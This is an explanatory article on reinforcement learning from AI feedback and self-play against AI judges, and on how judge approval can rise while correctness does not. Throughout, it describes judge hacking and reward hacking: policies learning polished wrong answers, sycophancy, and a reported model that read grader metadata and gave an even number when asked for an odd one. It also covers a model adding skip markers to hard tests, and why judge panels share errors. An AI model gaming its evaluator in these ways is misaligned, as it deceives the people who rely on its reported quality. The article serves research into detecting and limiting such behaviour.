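# Training AI systems against AI judges: self-play comparisons and the risk of pleasing the judge instead of solving the task

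## What it means to train a model against an AI judge

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model with rewards based on another language model's judgments. The model in training writes answers, the other model, called the judge, rates them, and a training algorithm makes answers like the highly rated ones more probable. Developers use RLAIF in post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into a usable assistant. The method is appealing mostly because it needs no stock of correct answers and few or no human graders. The drawback is that the reward depends on the judge's rating, and a wrong answer can sometimes get a high one.

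The model being trained is called the policy. The judge is a language model whose verdict on an answer, or on a pair of answers, serves as a score. The training algorithm receives the resulting number as the reward, and each training step slightly adjusts the policy's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) toward higher reward. The judge's weights usually stay fixed. Many judges are reference-free, meaning they receive the question and the answer but no correct answer to compare it with.

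### One prompt, from sampling to update

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on a set of grade-school word problems called GSM8K. The set-up is simple enough to follow by hand. In one problem Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. How many did they draw altogether? (Peter drew 8, Quincy 28, and the total is 41.)

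The policy writes eight answers to each problem, which differ because the software picks each word partly at random. The judge receives the problem and one answer, followed by the question "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." Wang subtracts the judge's internal score for the word No from its score for Yes and passes the difference through a curve, fitted before training, that yields a reward between 0 and 1. At step 57 of one run, the larger policy worked out Peter's 8 and Quincy's 28 correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model nearly five times the policy's size, gave this answer 0.82, enough to count as accepted.

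Wang's training algorithm was GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. A reward of 0.82 means little alone, since every answer to an easy problem might score 0.9. GRPO compares each answer with the others for the same prompt by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the eight rewards averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20 (invented figures). The answer with the wrong sum, which scored 0.82, would come out at +1.1. The update would make that whole answer more probable, including the wrong sum, and make answers below the mean less probable. If all eight answers score the same, the policy learns nothing from them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey by Wang (a different Wang), Ramnath and colleagues, explains that the group's average replaces a second model, which older methods had to train to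 predict the expected reward. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy.

Developers often prefer pairwise comparisons for tasks like writing a covering letter, which are harder to judge with a yes-or-no verdict than arithmetic is. The policy writes two answers to the same prompt, and the judge picks the better one. The judging prompt in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) requires the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, depth and several other qualities, disregard the answers' length and the order in which they appear, and end with a single letter that names the winner.

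A judge may still be influenced by the order of the texts it compares, even when told to ignore it. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of models trained on moral argument, the judge compares each pair twice with the positions swapped, and a preference counts only if the same text wins both times. On a large set of arguments that people had already ranked, a judge with 4 billion parameters did not pick the same text both times for 33.5% of the pairs, compared with 10.7% for a judge with 31 billion parameters.

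The usual way to learn from such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that a policy can learn from preferences through a simple classification loss, with no separate reward model or reinforcement-learning loop. DPO keeps a frozen reference model, typically the policy as it stood before this training. For each pair, it compares the policy's probabilities for the two answers with the reference model's, then adjusts the policy's weights to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The adjustment is largest for pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. Basic DPO ignores how good either answer is, so even when both are wrong, the policy learns to write more like the preferred one.

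### Why developers use judges

A judge is mostly unnecessary where a program can check the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2025) separates training on verifiable rewards from preference training. Verifiable rewards work for domains such as mathematics and code, while preference training deals with style and other qualities that are hard to measure. Lambert writes that the reward in preference training is "at best a proxy objective", and that a policy that optimises it too hard drifts away from what the developers wanted.

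Much useful work can't be checked by a program. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that nearly every task has some element no program can score. Code can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain, and there is no test suite for writing quality or open-ended research. People could grade these things, but slowly, and an AI agent's single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect each generation of models to supply rewards for training the next.

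The practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices, typically from tens of thousands of human labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) kept the human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with a model's choices. The policy wrote two responses to a harmful request, and a model picked the better one according to a principle from a written list of roughly ten, the "constitution" of the title. A preference model trained on many such choices then scored each new answer. Bai and colleagues called the reinforcement stage "RL from AI Feedback". Their reasons for using it were that it was efficient, that developers could change the objective without collecting new labels, and that supervision might keep pace with more capable systems.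 They also warned that it would automate decisions further and perhaps obscure them.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade chat models' answers out of ten on a benchmark called MT-Bench. The use of AI judges to evaluate models spread that year, and "LLM-as-a-judge" became a standard method. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) attributes the method's popularity to its scalability, adaptability and low cost.

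A year later, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on its own judgments. After some initial fine-tuning, Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to a prompt and scored each from 0 to 5 against a list of criteria, three times to reduce noise. The best and worst answers became a DPO pair, and the updated model repeated the procedure. Across the three versions of the model, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a public leaderboard rose from 9.94% to 20.44%. Mathematics and logical reasoning were among the tasks that did not improve. GPT-4 judged the leaderboard comparisons, so a language model provided both the reward and this evidence that the reward had worked, though not the same one.

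### Three arrangements called self-play

Researchers took the term "self-play" from game programs that improve by playing against copies of themselves. In language model training, the term covers three arrangements, and a claim about one may not hold for the others.

In self-grading, one model writes the answers and also judges them. Yuan and colleagues' method works this way, and so does the training that Zhou (2026) tested in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. In Zhou's test, a model answers a problem, judges its own answer without a reference, and is trained with DPO to prefer answers it accepted over those it rejected. A model that makes a certain mistake when writing may miss the same mistake when judging. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) raises this concern about the accuracy of rewards when the policy and the judge are the same model. The judge also changes during training, which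 Yuan and colleagues considered an advantage because their model's rankings came to agree better with human ones.

In self-comparison, a judge picks between answers from the same policy. The judge may be a separate model. Constitutional AI uses self-comparison, since both responses in each pair come from the same policy. The answers being compared get better or worse as the policy does, and the share of comparisons an answer wins can serve as its reward. A model may also judge the pairs it wrote, as in the self-rewarded training of *Consistency Is Not Validity*, in which case it is doing both self-comparison and self-grading.

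In the remaining arrangement, one model plays two roles. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in the research paper that shares its title with the Google DeepMind post, trained a single policy to act both as an author, Alice, who solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and as a critic, Bob, who argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker judge with fixed weights reads the exchange and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. This gives Bob an incentive to point out errors, which a model grading its own work lacks, but also an incentive to find fault with correct solutions. Both Alice's and Bob's answers update the same weights. Bob's only purpose is to make the reward more accurate, so after training the developers keep Alice's opening answer and discard the rest of the debate.

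### Reward hacking, judge hacking, sycophancy and reward-seeking

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the intended task. When the errors are a judge's, Wang and others call this judge hacking. Sycophancy means sacrificing accuracy to please the person or model doing the evaluation. Kenton and colleagues list it, with bragging and misleading the user, among the behaviours that faulty rewards tend to encourage. Reward-seeking describes why a model behaves as it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, uses the term for a model that represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition does not specify whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

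The picture problem can separate all four. Suppose a user writes, "I make the total 31. Is that right?"

A policy that replies "Yes, well done" to a user's wrong answer is sycophantic, whether or not the reply affects its reward. If the judge mistakes such replies for good ones and training makes them more frequent, this is also judge hacking. Judge hacking can happen without flattery, as when the user has offered no opinion but training produces more and more neat derivations of a wrong answer because the judge accepts them. A single mistaken acceptance is only noise. If a faulty checking program passes blank answers and the policy learns to submit them, that is reward hacking with no judge involved. A policy that gives the correct sum because it infers that its grader rewards correct sums is reward-seeking, even though the user gets the right answer.

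A model can flatter without seeking reward, and it can seek reward while behaving well. Højmark and colleagues give a coding example of hacking without reward-seeking, in which a model might add a "skip" marker to every difficult test out of a narrow learned habit, without reasoning about how it will be scored. They also built test models that were sycophantic towards a chosen party, which was the user in one version and the developer's leadership in another, so flattery need not be aimed at the grader. As an example of harmful reward-seeking, they report a model from late in a training run that was asked for a random odd number. The request came with a stray-looking block of metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model reasoned its way to an even number and returned 4. Most cases will be harder to identify, because a correct answer such as 41 looks the same whether or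 not the model was seeking reward. A test for reward-seeking therefore has to change what the model believes about its grader and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

### What has to be measured

A policy's reward can rise because it is getting better at the task or because it is getting better at fooling the judge. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs both the judge's verdicts and a measure of success that isn't used in training. In mathematics, this measure can be an answer key hidden from both the judge and the policy.

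In Zhou's experiment, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed near 0.20. The answer format deliberately held accuracy low by suppressing written reasoning. Training against a judge can also improve accuracy. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO on a judge's reward raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 72.2% to 76.8%. The same training reached 76.9% with the answer key as the reward and 72.8% with random rewards. Researchers needed correct answers to tell which of the two experiments had improved its model's mathematics.

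In the Google DeepMind runs without a critic, the judge's reward kept climbing while true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. A single check near the peak would have made the run look successful. Kenton and colleagues therefore track how well the judge's verdicts correlate with the truth at each training step, and treat a decline as reward hacking.

Flat accuracy under a judge's reward may only mean that the training was too short or the policy too weak to learn. To test this, Wang repeated the same training with correctness as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 percentage points on problems held back from training, so the judge seems responsible for that policy's lack of improvement. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so we can't confidently attribute its flat accuracy to the judges.

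Essays and research plans have no answer key. As a stand-in for the truth, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger judge that is kept out of training, often called a gold judge. This is less reliable than an answer key, because when both judges' approval rises, the policy may have improved or it may have found a flaw that the two judges share.

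## How comparisons between a model's own answers become a reward

A judge that compares two answers decides which is better, but an algorithm such as GRPO needs a numerical reward for each answer. In self-comparison, the policy writes several answers to one prompt, the judge compares them with each other, and each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

### Win rates as rewards

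The preference function, P(y beats y′ | x), is the probability that the judge prefers answer y to answer y′ on prompt x. It is a probability because a judge may give different verdicts on the same pair at different times. The probabilities that y beats y′ and that y′ beats y add up to 1, so if the first is 0.6, the second is 0.4. Two identical answers each win with probability 0.5.

The self-play reward of an answer y is its expected win rate against the policy, which is the average of P(y beats y′ | x) over the answers y′ that the policy would write. There are too many possible answers to compute this average exactly, so developers estimate it from a small sample. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, used five answers per prompt.

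An answer's win rate depends on the answers it is compared with. An answer that beats most of what the policy writes early in training may be only average later, even though neither the answer nor the judge has changed. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes the win rate as a reward model that depends on the policy, and likens it to a curriculum that gets harder as the learner improves.

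### Three answers and one update

Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answer to an arithmetic problem (the figures are invented). It writes C, which is correct and terse, with probability 0.5; M, which is correct but wordy, with probability 0.3; and W, which is wrong but polished, with probability 0.2. The judge is slightly biased toward polish. It picks W over C with probability 0.60, W over M with probability 0.55, and M over C with probability 0.55.

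C's reward is its average score against its opponents, weighted by their shares. C scores 0.5 against another C, 0.45 against M, and 0.40 against W, so its reward is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.465. The same calculation gives M 0.515 and W 0.565, so the wrong answer gets the highest reward.

The textbook way to act on these rewards is the multiplicative-weights update:

new share of y = old share of y × exp(η × win rate of y) ÷ Z

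Here η is the step size, and Z is the number that makes the new shares add up to 1. With a step size of 2, the update multiplies C's share by 2.53, M's by 2.80 and W's by 3.10, then divides all three by 2.73. W's share rises from 0.20 to about 0.23. The judge then compares answers from the new policy, which gives new win rates, and the procedure repeats.

| Answer | Starting share | First win rate | Share after 1 update | After 10 | After 50 |
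|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (correct, terse) | 0.50 | 0.465 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| M (correct, wordy) | 0.30 | 0.515 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| W (wrong, polished) | 0.20 | 0.565 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

The policy starts out correct 80% of the time, but this falls to 47% after ten updates and about 1% after fifty. The judge has only a mild bias toward the wrong answer, with a 40% chance of picking the right one in any single comparison with C, but repeated updates compound that bias.

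### Cyclic preferences and the von Neumann winner

W takes over because it beats each of the other answers. In some sets of preferences, no option beats all the others. Swamy and colleagues give an example in which option a beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. No scoring system can reproduce these preferences, because a would have to score higher than c, c higher than d, and d higher than a.

Cycles can arise when developers pool the preferences of people who disagree, or when a single judge weighs several criteria. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer is better on two of three criteria, and ranks three answers from best to worst as a, c, d on accuracy, c, d, a on depth, and d, a, c on clarity. Then a beats c on accuracy and clarity, c beats d on accuracy and depth, and d beats a on depth and clarity.

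Game theory offers a definition of "best" that survives cycles. Imagine two policies that each answer the same prompt, with the judge's preference as the score. The von Neumann winner, also known as the minimax winner, is the policy that does best against its worst-case opponent:

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π beats π′) ]

Any policy scores one half against a copy of itself, so the winner is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. The winner picks each option a third of the time in the cycle of a, c and d, and always writes W in the three-answer example.

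*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) argues that such mixtures represent a divided population better than a single score does. It imagines three groups of people whose pooled preferences form a cycle. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, a reward model gives one answer a marginally higher score, and a policy that maximises the score writes only that answer. A tiny shift in the population can make the policy switch entirely to another answer, whereas the equilibrium policy still gives each answer about a third of the time. This is a good argument when people disagree about taste, but it is weaker for an arithmetic problem, where only one answer is correct and such a policy would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

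### How the algorithms approach the equilibrium

Swamy and colleagues prove that, because the game is symmetric, training for its two players needs only one model. If two identical copies train against each other, they receive the same feedback and make the same updates, so they stay identical. Training one copy against itself therefore gives the same result. Their algorithm, SPO, rewards each attempt with its win rate against other attempts by the same model.

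The proof concerns the average of all the policies that training produces, and the latest policy may never settle. In one SPO experiment, a simulated four-legged robot moved on a plane, and the preference function favoured positions slightly further round a circle, so some other position always beat the current one. The robot's end position kept moving round the circle as training went on, and only the average over training matched the equilibrium. All the experiments in that paper used small discrete problems or simulated control tasks, and none trained a language model.

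Developers would rather deploy one model than a mixture of every model from a training run, so Nash-MD, an algorithm by Munos and colleagues, changes the opponent. The policy's answers compete with those of a blend of the current and initial policies, and the game penalises the policy for moving away from the initial one. The last policy then converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, at least in the simplified setting of the proof, where the policy stores a separate probability for every answer. In the three-answer example, a penalty weight of 0.1 would leave W at about 35%, which is much better than letting it approach 100% but still above its original 20%. W's final share depends on the size of the penalty, the starting shares and the judge's bias, but not on which answers are correct.

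SPPO, from Wu and colleagues, is one of two other algorithms that bring the multiplicative update to large language models by approximating it on sampled answers. It sets a target for each answer: the logarithm of the answer's probability should change by η × (win rate − ½). An answer therefore becomes more likely if it wins more than half its comparisons, less likely if it wins fewer than half, and keeps the same probability if it wins exactly half. DPO sets no target for individual answers. It widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, and can do so by making the rejected one less likely while barely changing the probability of the preferred one.

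Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) starts from the same win rates but learns from pairs, and its practical version closely resembles repeated rounds of DPO. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rank several of the policy's answers together with one that GPT-4 had written, and trained only on pairs with a clear margin between winner and loser. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard, their 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 7% to 33%. GPT-4 was both the teacher and the judge in training, and a GPT-4 model also judged the leaderboard, so the result measures agreement with GPT-4 more than quality in general.

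### What "improvement" means in these proofs

Rosset and colleagues prove that each exact update produces a policy that beats the previous one at least half the time, by a margin that grows with how far the policy has moved. They call this monotonic improvement and state explicitly that it is relative to the preference function. If that function is a flawed judge, the theorem guarantees steady improvement only by that judge's standards. In the three-answer example, the policy after fifty updates beats the starting policy in about 56% of comparisons, but its answers are almost always wrong.

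This problem would also arise without self-play. A reward model fitted to the same verdicts would rank W first, and a policy trained to maximise its score would learn to favour W.

Self-play removes one warning sign, because a policy's mean win rate against itself is always one half. In every comparison between two of its answers, one answer's gain is the other's loss, so the average can't change. At the start of the example, the average is 0.5 × 0.465 + 0.3 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 0.565 = 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 after fifty updates. A developer therefore can't use this number to detect progress or decline. The win rate against a fixed opponent, such as the starting policy, can change, but it only measures the judge's approval.

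Wu and colleagues found that training can make a model's answers score better with the judge while making the model less accurate at math. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for three rounds with each of several methods. The judge was PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model trained on human comparisons. With every method, PairRM preferred each round's model to the previous one. On GSM8K, a set of math problems scored against an answer key, the model trained with repeated DPO fell from 41.9% before training to 40.3%, then 40.0%, then 32.3%. The SPPO model ended at 42.7%, slightly above where it started.

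PairRM also ranked the final model from a third method, IPO, above the final SPPO model, but SPPO scored higher on benchmarks that used GPT-4 as judge or answer keys. Wu and colleagues think IPO had exploited PairRM's bias towards long answers.

The figures show that a judge can prefer every new version of a model while the model gets worse at something its users care about. The fall on GSM8K doesn't prove that PairRM rewarded wrong arithmetic, though. The training prompts were general instructions, and training a model for other things can weaken its arithmetic. The DPO model's scores on two of the other benchmarks, which test science questions and common misconceptions, rose by about one point or more.

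### Tournaments instead of all pairs

Comparing every answer with every other soon takes a lot of computation. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and sixteen make 120. For each pair the judge reads two texts, which may be long research reports, and it reads them twice if the developers swap the order to cancel position effects. To reduce the number of comparisons, researchers have started to borrow brackets and seedings from sports tournaments.

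In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models that use search tools to plan trips and write research reports. They tried five tournament formats with groups of eight answers. Two of the formats use an anchor, the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next word. The win rates below come from Open-Travel, a travel-planning benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built, and measure how often judges preferred their model's answer to one from a strong commercial model. Before reinforcement learning, the model's win rate was 16.4%.

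| Format | How it ranks the answers | Comparisons for 8 answers | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | Every answer meets every other | 28 | 32.9% |
| Seeded single elimination | All meet the anchor, and the results set the bracket | 14 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination | Two losses put an answer out; random first pairings | about 14 | 30.2% |
| Swiss system | Answers with equal records meet in each round | 12 | 28.3% |
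| Anchor only | Each answer meets the anchor once | 7 | 27.8% |

Seeding matters because a random draw may pair the two best answers in the first round, and the loser then ranks among the weakest. Zhang and colleagues chose seeded single elimination, which came within half a point of the round robin's win rate with half as many comparisons. However, the benchmark has only 250 test tasks, so chance alone could easily move these win rates by about three points, and the top three formats may be equally good.

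Whatever the format, each answer's rank determines its reward. The best answer gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. The update then works as in GRPO.

In the main comparison on Open-Travel, ArenaRL had a win rate of 41.8%, while ordinary GRPO with absolute scores had 16.4%, no better than before reinforcement learning. Some of ArenaRL's advantage may come from what its judge saw during training rather than from how it compared answers. That judge read the reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer, whereas the judge in the GRPO runs read only the final answer. The benchmark's judges, two commercial language models from different families, scored the reasoning too.

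The research-report results include the share of test tasks on which each model finished a valid answer, which does not depend on a judge's taste. ArenaRL finished 99%, the GRPO model 17%, and the model before reinforcement learning 32%. Unfinished runs were mostly caused by the model running out of room for text. The win rates, 64.3% for ArenaRL and 25.2% for GRPO, count only finished answers, so the GRPO figure is based on about 17 cases.

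In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use unseeded brackets and repeat them to reduce the effect of bad luck. A bracket of eight answers takes seven comparisons (four in the first round, two in the second and one in the final), and each win earns a point. After one bracket, half of the answers have no points and nothing separates them, so the researchers shuffle the answers, run more brackets and rescale the total points to lie between 0 and 1. Shuffling also helps when preferences are cyclic, because the winner of a single bracket then depends on which answers happened to be paired.

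The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports and tested it on Deep Research Bench. Before this training, the model scored 32.1. After one pass through the training data, it scored 52.3 when trained with three brackets per prompt (21 judge calls) and 46.3 when trained with comparisons of every pair (28 calls).

We can't tell from these results which number of brackets is best, because they are uneven and each setting had only one training run. Four brackets per prompt took as much judging as comparing all pairs and scored only 46.3. The three-bracket run dropped to 47.8 after a second pass, when the best tournament setting reached 55.1 and all pairs 50.6. The same model, Qwen2.5-72B, also gave both the rewards and the benchmark scores, so a policy that had learned this judge's weaknesses would have scored well on the benchmark. Yang and colleagues report that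 the method remains effective under other judges, but they warn that tournaments don't remove a judge's errors. In the three-answer example, W would be the most likely winner of any bracket it entered.

### Relative or absolute scores

The main argument for comparisons is that scores given to answers one at a time are too noisy to separate similar answers. As a policy improves, its answers to a given prompt become more alike, and a judge may score them all between 0.8 and 0.9. Zhang and colleagues had a judge score the same answers repeatedly and found that the scores for one answer varied about as much as the scores of different answers in the group. GRPO amplifies this noise because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which is tiny when the scores are close together. Zhang and colleagues call this problem discriminative collapse.

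Comparisons help if a judge can pick the better of two similar answers even when it can't score them consistently. That seems plausible, but ranking can also be unreliable. The top answer in a group always gets a reward of 1 and the bottom answer gets 0, even if all eight are equally good and their order is pure chance, so the model is trained on differences that don't exist. Absolute scoring can give all eight the same score, which provides GRPO with no training signal.

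Yang and colleagues add that an absolute 7 out of 10 may mean different things for different prompts and at different stages of training, and that a policy can reach the top score on easy criteria, such as tidy formatting, while evidence and insight lag behind. Their results are mixed on whether comparisons are needed to fix these problems. After the second pass, GDPO, which scores each answer separately but normalises each criterion on its own, reached 50.7, matching the result from comparing all pairs. Absolute scoring was also much faster, taking about 11 hours of training time, compared with 68 for three brackets and 89 for all pairs.

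Munos and colleagues instead argue that a reward model learns its scores from the answers in its training data, so the scores may mislead once the policy writes something unlike them. A preference model compares two answers directly, so they expect its verdicts to depend less on where the answers came from, and they hope this will help avoid reward hacking. PairRM, a preference model, shows the limits of that hope because it appears to overrate length. Comparing two answers side by side won't correct the verdict if they differ mainly in a feature that the judge overrates.

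### Judges that change during training

One way to keep a judge from becoming outdated is to keep training it. In their control tasks, Swamy and colleagues tested reward models that learned from new comparisons throughout the run. When they froze the reward model partway through, performance consistently declined. The new comparisons were reliable, though, because they came from a preference function that the experimenters had defined as correct.

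Self-rewarding training has no such source, and each update changes the policy and the judge together. Yuan and colleagues' model became a better judge during training, but a toy case shows how a model's judging can also get worse. Suppose a model gives either a right or a wrong answer to a problem, and when judging, it prefers the right answer exactly as often as it gives that answer. If it is right 60% of the time, one update with step size 2 raises that to about 65%, and its judging improves by the same amount, so the next step is larger. If it is right 40% of the time, the same update lowers that to 35%, and its judging gets worse. Training would make the model more consistent on every problem, but more accurate only on those it already tended to get right.

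With the fixed judge in the earlier example, W gained on C by the same factor at every update. Here the factor increases, because the judge's bias grows along with the habit it rewards.

The published self-rewarding results don't show how much of the improvement came from better answers rather than longer ones. The win rate of Yuan and colleagues' model on AlpacaEval 2.0 roughly doubled over three versions, but its average answer also grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552, according to figures that Wu and colleagues collected. Judges on that leaderboard tend to favour long answers, and the comparison includes no length-corrected win rate for these models.

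Self-rewarding can also become less effective once a model gives nearly all its answers top marks, because its best and worst answers then hardly differ and the model learns little from a DPO pair made from them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes this kind of saturation to training that improves the answers but neglects the judging. It adds a third role, in which the model compares its own verdicts and learns from the ones it prefers. The method also picks the shorter answer when scores are close, to limit length. The third role gives the judge some training, but the feedback still comes from the same model, which may miss an error in a verdict just as it missed the error in the answer.

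## Why a judge's approval can rise without correctness

A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts can mistakenly reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Its approval of a policy depends on how often it makes each mistake and how often the policy is right, so approval can rise while accuracy stays the same.

### Approval, accuracy and the gap between them

Let a be the policy's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then:

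approval = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR

Before self-play, Zhou's 4-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 20.9%. When it judged its own answers, it accepted 96.4% of the correct ones and 65.1% of the wrong ones. Weighting these rates by the shares of correct and wrong answers gives 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 ≈ 0.716, which is the approval rate Zhou measured. About 72% of the answers this judge accepted were wrong, before any training against it.

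Subtracting accuracy from approval gives the judge–truth gap:

gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × (1 − TPR)

The first term counts the wrong answers the judge accepts, and the second counts the correct answers it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, where it equals the policy's error rate, 1 − a. It is negative when the judge rejects more correct answers than it accepts wrong ones.

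In Zhou's training, the false-positive rate rose to 0.906. With accuracy and the true-positive rate held at their starting values, that increase alone raises approval from 0.716 to 0.918 and the gap from 0.507 to 0.709, although the policy solves no more problems than before.

Under this formula, raising accuracy by ten percentage points from Zhou's starting point would have raised approval by only 3.1 points, because the judge already accepted 65.1% of wrong answers. Raising the false-positive rate by ten points would have raised approval by 7.9 points, because 79.1% of the answers were wrong. If the policy were 90% accurate and the judge were the same, that increase in the false-positive rate would raise approval by only one point.

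Zhou calls 1 − a, the ceiling on the gap between approval and accuracy, a falsifiable bound. If a is the policy's current accuracy, the bound always holds, because approval can't exceed 100%. It can fail only if a is the starting accuracy and accuracy falls during training. The policy in the earlier three-answer example began at 80% accuracy, which would put the ceiling at 0.2, but it ended at about 1%, where the gap could reach 0.99.

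### Why a judge may go by plausibility

If a reference-free judge can't work out the solution, it has to rely on signs of quality, such as steps that follow from each other and no contradictions. These signs are useful as long as wrong answers tend to lack them.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. In the examples the researchers examined, strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, while weak models contradicted themselves. The false-positive rate therefore depends on both the judge and the policy, so it can change during training even if the judge's weights don't.

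Judges in the same study often wrote their own solution and compared it with the answer under review. This helps only if the judge's solution is right. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own solution.

A judge that can solve a problem may still accept wrong answers to it. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems when it worked alone, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers when told to solve each problem itself and to reject when uncertain. Zhou attributes this to anchoring, in which the candidate answer influences the judge's attempt to solve the problem independently. Zhou's standard judge also had only 256 tokens for its verdict and explanation, which may have contributed.

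### A judge that commits to an answer first

Suppose the judge must write down its own final answer before it uses the candidate, and accepts only if the two match exactly. If the candidate is wrong, a match means that the judge is wrong too. Zhou's independence bound follows:

FPR ≤ 1 − s

Here s is the judge's accuracy on the problems the policy got wrong. Independence lets us measure s by testing the judge alone. A judge that copies the candidate answer would have a much lower s when it sees a wrong answer.

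With s at 0.93, the ceiling is 0.07. When Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer first, with the candidate still in view, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems. The judge that was only told to solve the problem accepted wrong answers at ten times the ceiling, so it can't have been solving independently and then comparing. Zhou also calculates that at least 2Δ² nats of information, or about 1.2 bits here, passed from the candidate into this judge's answer, where Δ is the excess over the ceiling. That calculation assumes the judge wrote a solution and compared it, as instructed. If it skipped this step, the excess shows only that it ignored the instruction.

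The committed judge did better than its ceiling because a false acceptance requires the judge and the policy to reach the same wrong answer. This is uncommon in arithmetic, where many wrong answers are possible. A yes-no question has only one wrong answer, so the judge would accept the policy's wrong answer whenever its own answer was also wrong, and the false-positive rate would equal 1 − s.

The bound is weaker when the judge and the policy fail on the same problems. If the policy solves 80% of problems, the judge solves 90%, and the policy also fails every problem the judge fails, then the judge solves only half of the problems the policy got wrong. The bound is then 0.5, rather than the 0.1 suggested by the judge's overall accuracy. Self-grading is especially prone to these shared failures.

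Committing first can do harm if the judge can't do the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems, without any training, by letting a judge choose among 16 candidate programs and measuring the gap between its approval of the chosen programs and their results on hidden tests. Committing first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637. The bound doesn't strictly apply to programs, because two correct programs can look different and the judge still has to decide whether they are equivalent. Essays and research plans have no final answer to match.

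### Why a panel of judges can share a mistake

If three judges each accepted half of all wrong answers and their errors were independent, all three would accept only one wrong answer in eight. Zhou argues that the errors of reference-free judges aren't independent, because these judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks.

The argument gives each wrong answer a plausibility z and writes qᵢ(z) for the probability that judge i accepts it. It assumes that one such number captures everything the judges have in common, that no judge becomes less likely to accept an answer as z rises, and that the judges' remaining errors are independent. For a panel that must be unanimous:

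FPR of the panel = average of q₁(z) × … × qₙ(z) ≥ FPR₁ × … × FPRₙ

For example, suppose half of a policy's wrong answers are plain and half are polished, and each of three judges accepts 20% of the plain ones and 90% of the polished ones. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 0.55. If the judges' errors were independent, a panel that accepts an answer only when all three judges do would have a false-positive rate of 0.55³, or 0.17. Its actual rate is the average of 0.2³ and 0.9³, or 0.37. If training makes every wrong answer polished, the panel's rate rises to 0.73.

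Zhou's proof also covers majority voting and any other rule under which an extra vote to accept can't cause a rejection. If every judge is almost certain to accept an answer, the panel is too.

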